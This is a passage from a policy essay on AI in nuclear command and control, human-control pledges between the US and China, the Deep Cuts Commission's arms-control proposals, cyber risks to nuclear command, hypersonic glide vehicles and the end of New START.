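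Fella and Bumeder also suggest that states promise to stay out of each other's NC3 systems. They note that Western armed forces in particular plan to disrupt an enemy's decision-making early in a war. Those forces would give up a real advantage under such a promise, so it would be more meaningful than most declarations and harder to obtain.

### What a pledge of human control would do

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kühn and Williams had suggested something similar earlier that year, but insisted that behavioural measures should impose meaningful rather than merely symbolic constraints.

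The pledge clearly rules out a computer that detects an attack and launches missiles on its own authority. Other cases are less clear. A president who authorizes a general in advance to launch keeps the pledge, since the general is human. A president who switches on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis could say that switching it on was the human decision. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could leave port on a human order and then find its own way to a target. The pledge does not settle whether that counts as human control.

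The pledge also allows AI to be used for warning and advice. In a hypothetical case, satellites report several launches. One program combines their data with radar signals and rates an attack as 96 per cent certain. Another drafts three responses and recommends the second. An officer endorses the assessment, and the president, with four minutes left, chooses the recommended response. Both governments could say that the pledge had been kept because people made every decision, even if the warning was false.

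The United States made a broader promise in its 2022 nuclear policy review, which requires a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" presumably covers early warning. But the promise requires only that a person take part, and does not limit how much of the person's information comes from software.

Su and colleagues report that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and directing forces. The two governments could therefore both promise to keep humans in charge of NC3 but mean different systems.

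A rival would have great difficulty verifying these controls. It could read published procedures, watch exercises and perhaps learn from spies how many officers staff a command post. None of that would show whether the officers can question the software's output, or whether a hidden setting lets the software act without them. A state can hope to detect cheating on a missile treaty before a war, but it might discover a violation of these controls only after missiles had been launched.

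After the two countries' talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. This goes further than the 2024 statement in one respect, because it covers conventional operations, where Fella and Bumeder see much of the danger. It is weaker in another, because an officer who clicks "confirm" on a list of targets is involved but may have little control. In his reported remarks, Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or define a "major" operation, and neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military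 AI*.

Two months earlier, the same leaders had agreed on steps that are easier to observe. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also says the two militaries intend to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also reports the channel and the military work.

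These steps are informal and concern conduct, much as Kühn and Williams had recommended. The two had feared that Trump's return to office might fundamentally change American policy, but his administration agreed to the steps, which lends some support to their approach. It is unclear whether officers would use the channel in a crisis, and Xinhua did not specify in its list that the channel covers military incidents.

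### Objections and replies

In July 2024, IFSH held a discussion with outside specialists in Geneva, alongside a preparatory meeting for the review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 80 people attended. According to IFSH's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network described what is known about AI in NC3 and the nuclear powers' plans for it. Wilfred Wan of SIPRI assessed the consequences for security, and Jana Baldus of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt discussed where governments could negotiate controls.

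Saltini and Wan have both since questioned how much promises of human control achieve. Saltini and a co-author argued that, without benchmarks and a governance framework, such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". SIPRI's 2025 report, which Wan co-wrote, quotes that judgement and concludes more mildly that a commitment may not protect anyone unless states define what it requires, hold somebody accountable and set technical standards. The German Foreign Office funded both the SIPRI report and IFSH's project, so the two institutes' shared interest in governance is not entirely independent.

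One reply is that a pledge hardly needs verification if leaders already want to keep control. Fella and Bumeder treat it mainly as a signal that a state is willing to rely less on nuclear threats. They compare it to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which nobody could verify either. They also suggest that states unilaterally disclose some of their safeguards and any dangerous behaviour they find in their own systems. This would reveal less than handing over code.

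The reply works better for some states than for others. A government that fears a surprise strike on its leaders has a reason to automate retaliation, so its pledge not to do so would be least reliable. The commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His statement was about the current state of the technology and did not rule out automating the decision later.

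A more damaging objection is that the pledge addresses the less likely danger. Fella and Bumeder themselves call human control necessary but insufficient, and SIPRI's proposals also extend well beyond the launch decision. They call for nuclear powers to identify which features of AI they find destabilising in each command function, and then agree on ways to reduce the risks. They also include a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might have to cover any drone able to carry a nuclear warhead, since a state could otherwise call it conventional. For AI that tracks submarines or photographs naval bases, they suggest rules of conduct like those Washington and Moscow adopted for encounters at sea.

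Some of SIPRI's ideas transfer poorly to nuclear systems, such as a shutdown mechanism borrowed from the safety commitments of commercial AI companies. A chatbot can be switched off fairly safely, but switching off a warning system during an alert could leave officers unable to detect an attack. An attacker would therefore have a strong reason to trigger the shutdown.

Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. They fear that a promise of human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, this objection led the United States to leave the principle out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. Governments might address the objection by promising, without implying that a person may launch a nuclear weapon, that no machine will.

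Fella and Bumeder's most practical answer to the verification problem is for states to keep observable physical steps between a decision and a launch, such as moving warheads from central storage to military units. A false warning, whether from AI or a faulty satellite, would then be less likely to lead straight to a launch, and rivals could watch the storage sites from space. The United States and Russia would have to give up much of their ability to fire within minutes. Warheads in storage are also easier to destroy in a first strike, and a state that moved them out during a crisis to protect them might appear to be preparing an attack.

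## The Deep Cuts Commission and its recommendations

Well before they wrote about AI, IFSH researchers proposed ways to slow down a nuclear launch, mainly through the Deep Cuts Commission. The commission is a Track II group, meaning that its members are experts and former officials from different countries who do not speak for their governments. IFSH founded it in 2013 with the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, and IMEMO, an international relations institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. The three institutions wanted to find ways to overcome obstacles to further American and Russian nuclear cuts.

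The original commission had 21 members, seven from each country, including Acton, Kühn and Victor Esin, a retired Russian colonel general. Commissioners endorse the assumptions behind each report but not necessarily every recommendation, so readers cannot tell who supported which recommendations. In 2021 the project added a Young Deep Cuts Commission of twelve people. According to the Russian Pugwash Committee's *Young Deep Cuts Commission* (2021), it sought students and professionals in their first or second year of practice, who would publish together and hold their own Track II discussions.

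### The Russian side since 2022

IFSH's announcement of the young commission still listed IMEMO as a partner. The Deep Cuts Project's *About us* now names only IFSH and the Arms Control Association as organisers, and gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. The imprint of *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (Fetter, Thies and Mizin, 2024), a commission brief from May 2024, already lists the Arms Control Association as the only partner. IMEMO therefore left the list between 2021 and May 2024. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine falls within that period, but the dates alone do not show who ended the partnership or why.

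Individual Russians have stayed involved. Victor Mizin, who co-wrote the 2024 brief, works at IMEMO. Daria Selezneva, who worked there in 2021, co-wrote a December 2025 brief on future formats of arms control, which is listed in IFSH's *Challenges to Deep Cuts*. Mizin and his IMEMO colleague Andrei Zagorski also signed the Deep Cuts Commission's *On Expiration of New START and Imperative for Enduring Nuclear Restraint* (2026), which gives their affiliations for identification only. Its 24 signatories include only these two of the seven original Russian members, but also only three of the original Germans and three of the original Americans. Most of the newer signatories are at Western institutions.

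### Three reports, 2014 to 2016

The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preparing for Deep Cuts* appeared in April 2014, weeks after Russia annexed Crimea, and some of it was already out of date. It states, for example, that neither Washington nor Moscow saw the other as an enemy. The commission judged that the next round of nuclear cuts had stalled. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Barack Obama wanted to go a third lower, but Russia first wanted to discuss American missile defences, precise conventional weapons and weapons in space. The commission proposed limits of 1,000 warheads and 500 missiles and bombers for each country, and repeated those numbers in its next two reports.

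The more important recommendation for nuclear command was to give leaders more time to decide. Both countries kept large numbers of warheads ready to launch immediately. The commission wanted them to declare that their leaders should have "hours or days instead of minutes" to decide, and to hold expert talks on procedures that would make this possible. It reasoned that a deterrent has to survive an attack, and that a force that can do so doesn't need to react instantly. Because missiles in fixed silos are well suited to a first strike but unlikely to survive one, the commission suggested reducing such weapons first. It also proposed a joint centre where NATO and Russian personnel would watch live radar data together.

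By April 2015 there was war in eastern Ukraine, and the Deep Cuts Commission's *Strengthening Stability in Turbulent Times* dealt mainly with preventing an accidental clash between Russia and NATO. Their aircraft and ships were meeting at close range, and some military aircraft flew with their transponders off. The commission called for renewed contact between the two sides' armed forces and for talks on incidents involving nuclear-capable units, perhaps including zones that bombers would avoid on training flights. It criticised NATO for suspending working-level talks with Russia when they were most needed. The commission considered arms control more valuable when relations were bad, because officers can correct each other's mistaken assumptions only if they are in touch.

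The Deep Cuts Commission's *Back from the Brink* (2016), which Kühn drafted with one American and one Russian colleague, contains the commission's most direct proposal on false alarms. Washington and Moscow already had Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchanged about 7,000 notifications in 2015 but could not react to an incident at short notice. The commission wanted American and Russian officers to sit together in a joint cell, with direct lines to both general staffs and NATO's military headquarters, so that they could clear up ambiguous signals from either side's early-warning or nuclear command systems within minutes.

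It is doubtful that such a cell could do much in the worst case, because an American officer would deny an attack whether or not one was under way, and might not know. The cell would be more useful when neither side had anything to hide. In 1995, for instance, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, although Norway had announced the launch. The precedent was also discouraging, since the two governments agreed in 2000 to build a joint warning centre in Moscow but never opened it.

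The 2016 report also singled out nuclear-armed cruise missiles. They are hard to detect, and the same aircraft can carry nuclear and conventional versions, so a country under attack may not know which kind is coming. The commission asked the United States to drop its planned air-launched model and Russia to phase out its new one, but neither did. Russia has since fired many conventional versions of its missile at Ukraine, but these strikes provide little evidence about the danger of confusion, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to launch in response to a misread warning.

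IFSH published the commission's statement *Turning the tide* in 2021, with a call for NATO, the United States and Russia to agree on an ambitious arms control agenda. That June, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to start a dialogue on strategic stability. In a further statement, also published by IFSH, the commission warned that tensions over Ukraine could lead to "a disastrous war". After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States suspended the dialogue.

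### Missile defence and weapons not yet built

Russia had long complained that NATO's missile defences in Europe could weaken its nuclear deterrent. For the 2014 report, IFSH simulated an interceptor chasing a Russian intercontinental missile. The planned interceptors, at 4.0 to 4.5 kilometres per second, were too slow to catch it. A somewhat faster interceptor, fired from ships in the Baltic, Norwegian or Barents Sea, might catch some missiles launched from western Russia. Russia therefore had some reason to worry about a later system, though not about the one NATO was building.

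The commission recommended that both countries declare each year how many interceptors they had and planned to have over the next ten years. In its 2015 report, it added that this would be enough only while defences remained weak, and that effective defences would have to be limited if nuclear cuts were to continue. Donald Trump's planned Golden Dome shield, as described, would overturn decades of deterrence theory and practice, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. By the commission's reasoning, annual declarations would no longer satisfy Moscow if the shield worked even moderately well.

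The project also released a working paper on anticipatory arms control, which means limiting weapons before states deploy them. The commission had tried something similar in 2015, when it urged talks on hypersonic glide vehicles while they were still in development. In 2014 it had thought that fast, long-range conventional weapons would probably not enter service before 2020. This was right for the United States, but Russia and China both deployed glide vehicles able to carry nuclear warheads in 2019, and China's can also carry conventional ones. Anticipatory limits are attractive because no state has to scrap weapons, but a state that expects to lead in a technology has little reason to accept them, and one that is behind may want to catch up first.

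### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

In a brief for the project, Andrew Futter of the University of Leicester wrote about hackers who might compromise early-warning or firing systems. According to IFSH's *New Publication*, he considered the danger greatest for the United States and Russia because their forces are large, varied and on high alert.

In *“Hacking” Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, Kier, Rand and Thies (2022) worked out for the young commission how such an attack could lead to nuclear war. Both countries were replacing old analogue equipment with digital parts. One American command system had used floppy disks until 2019, and almost nine in ten planned American nuclear modernisation programmes included new digital components. Any of these components may contain a flaw, or a fault that an adversary has planted. Both governments had also adopted wording that suggests they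 might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on their nuclear command systems.

Cyber weapons also make it harder to judge who is stronger. A state can display a missile to deter an opponent, but it has to hide a cyber weapon, because the opponent would otherwise fix the weakness it exploits. In a crisis, each side therefore knows which weaknesses it has found in the other's systems, but not which ones the other has found in its own. Both may conclude that they have the advantage and expect the other to back down.

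A state may also make the opposite mistake and attack what it takes for a conventional command network when it also carries nuclear orders. The victim might see this as the start of a nuclear strike, and could even mistake a technical failure for one. The pressure to launch quickly is greatest for a country with silo-based missiles, which it may lose if it waits. Kier and colleagues therefore want both countries to replace "launch under attack" with "decide under attack", a posture intended to give leaders enough time to understand a warning before they respond. The United States could make this change more easily than the brief's emphasis on silos might suggest, since its submarines would survive the loss of every silo.

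They also propose that only a head of state or government may approve cyber operations against another country's nuclear command systems. They do not propose a ban, because a state certain of an imminent nuclear attack might be able to prevent it this way. Fella and Bumeder's later suggestion, that states promise to stay out of these systems altogether, seems better. A government would rarely have such certainty, and to keep this option available, it would probably have to break into its rival's systems in peacetime, which could set off the escalation that Kier and colleagues describe.

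### The case of hypersonic glide vehicles

A rocket lifts a hypersonic glide vehicle towards space, as it would an ordinary warhead, but the vehicle re-enters the atmosphere early and manoeuvres as it glides to its target. Experts surveyed by IFSH rated hypersonic weapons among the technologies that do harm on every measure, but Fetter and colleagues think much of the alarm about them is unwarranted.

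Speed is the least of the problems posed by hypersonic glide vehicles. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2020) gives a flight time over 6,000 kilometres of 19 minutes for a glide vehicle and 25 minutes for a ballistic warhead on a normal path. Over 8,500 kilometres, the times are 28 and 31 minutes. The paper also finds that a ballistic missile on a flatter path would arrive two to four minutes before the glider. Nuclear planners have faced that possibility for decades. The Congressional Research Service (2026) agrees that a glider is no faster than a ballistic warhead, although its path is harder to predict.

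The more serious effect is on radar. The United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, but only after both satellites and radar have detected the attack. Satellites detect the heat of a launch almost at once. Ground radar detects a ballistic warhead early because the warhead flies high through space, but a glider at 40 to 50 kilometres stays below the horizon for much longer. Fetter and colleagues calculated the timing for an attack from the Russian base at Dombarovsky on the American missile field at Minot, North Dakota, on a path that passes almost directly over the American radar at Thule in Greenland.

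| Minutes after launch | Ballistic warhead | Glide vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radar at Thule detects the weapon | 9 | 18 |
| Last moment for a launch order | 23 | 20 |
| Impact at Minot | 32 | 29 |

The president must give the order at least nine minutes before impact for all the missiles to get away. The time left for a decision is therefore

$$t_{\text{decision}} = t_{\text{impact}} - 9 - t_{\text{radar}}$$

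This gives 32 − 9 − 9 = 14 minutes for the ballistic warhead and 29 − 9 − 18 = 2 minutes for the glider. Any other route would leave less time, because Thule is the best place to detect the approaching weapon.

Fetter and colleagues are not greatly worried by this result. Russia would need hundreds of gliders to threaten the 400 American silos, and if it built them, Washington could drop the radar requirement and use one set of satellites to detect the launch and another to detect the glider's heat in the atmosphere. That would probably restore most of the lost time, but both signals would come from infrared sensors in orbit. In 1983, satellites raised the false alarm, and the lack of radar confirmation helped Petrov to doubt them. If Washington kept the requirement, two minutes would be a strong argument for letting software assess the radar track, although the brief does not discuss this.

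They even see a benefit. The main American interceptors cannot hit anything below about 100 kilometres, so gliders should make Russia and China more confident that they could retaliate, and less inclined to build more missiles. The thesis *Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons* gives a reason for caution. It finds that conventional gliders might destroy silos about as well as nuclear ballistic missiles do, if they become as accurate as the United States intends, and recommends counting those of intercontinental range under treaty limits. Shorter warning for the defender is among the possible effects of hypersonic weapons that prompted the debate behind Montgomery and Yoshihara's *Speeding Toward Instability?*

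Fetter and colleagues do worry that a country can see a glider coming without knowing where it will land. If NATO fired one at a Russian airfield during a conventional war, Russian officers might fear that it was headed for a missile base or an early-warning radar in the same general direction, and fire their own missiles before they lost them. Gliders are also expensive, so the officers might assume that nobody would waste one on an airfield. The brief recommends that each side explain what its gliders are for, keep a hotline open between commanders, and let only the president or defence minister order the launch of any that could threaten strategic nuclear forces. An explanation given in peacetime might not reassure the other side much once missiles are in the air, but the rule on launch authority would help even if the other side never believed in it.

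### How little of this concerns AI

AI is almost absent from the commission's work. Neither the three main reports nor the hypersonic brief discusses it. The project's publication list includes only one title about AI, the June 2026 policy brief on Europe and China that contains Fella and Bumeder's chapter, and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation published it. The commission's February 2026 statement lists subjects for new American-Russian talks but does not name AI, though "other challenges to strategic stability" could include it.

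The commission's proposals are still relevant to AI because they concern the conditions in which officers would use it. A wrong assessment by a computer is much less dangerous if leaders have hours to check it.

### The end of New START

On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, as the commission had urged in 2016. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but kept observing the limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea. He later rejected it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

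The United States objected that the treaty left out China. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that true arms control is impossible without China. Another American official, DiNanno, suggested that the United States could now enlarge its arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that China's disarmament ambassador replied to him on 6 February that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Russia wants Britain and France to take part in negotiations.

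The Deep Cuts Commission responded by asking both countries to keep to the old limits and restart talks. This is a much more modest aim than in 2014, when it hoped to go a third below those limits. Most of the rest of the arms control structure it wanted to preserve is also gone. To save the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it had suggested that Russian inspectors open one or two randomly chosen launch tubes at American missile defence sites, in return for Russian openness about a suspect cruise missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

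### Whether such groups matter

This record makes it hard to argue that the commission has had much influence. The extension of New START is the clearest case of events matching its advice, but both governments had their own reasons to want it. The commission also attracts people who already believe in arms control, so its American and Russian members can probably agree on more than their governments would accept.

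The case for such groups depends less on immediate results. In its 2015 report, the commission argued that contact between experts is valuable in itself and can substitute for official talks when governments are not speaking. At the Pugwash conferences of the 1960s, for example, American scientists helped persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences could drive an arms race, some years before the two governments limited those defences by treaty. The joint cell proposed in 2016 could be useful in the same way, because if the governments ever want one, they will have a detailed plan that already has some Russian support.

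It is unclear how freely the Russian members can speak. IMEMO belongs to a state academy, and since 2022 Russian law has punished criticism of the army. Yet the 2024 brief that Mizin co-wrote refers to "Russia's invasion of Ukraine", a phrase that Moscow avoids. The 2026 statement, which has many more signatories, does not mention the war. Contact with Russian experts can evidently produce some frank work, especially on technical questions, and it costs very little compared with the weapons it concerns.

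A more practical weakness is that the commission has no Chinese members, which makes it poorly suited to some of today's problems. The United States will not negotiate without China, and the official talks on military AI are between those two countries. Dingli Shen of Fudan University in Shanghai did contribute to the 2015 report, but as an outside "friend" of the commission. The Sino-German conference where Fella and Bumeder first presented their ideas on AI comes closer to filling this gap, but it had no American side.
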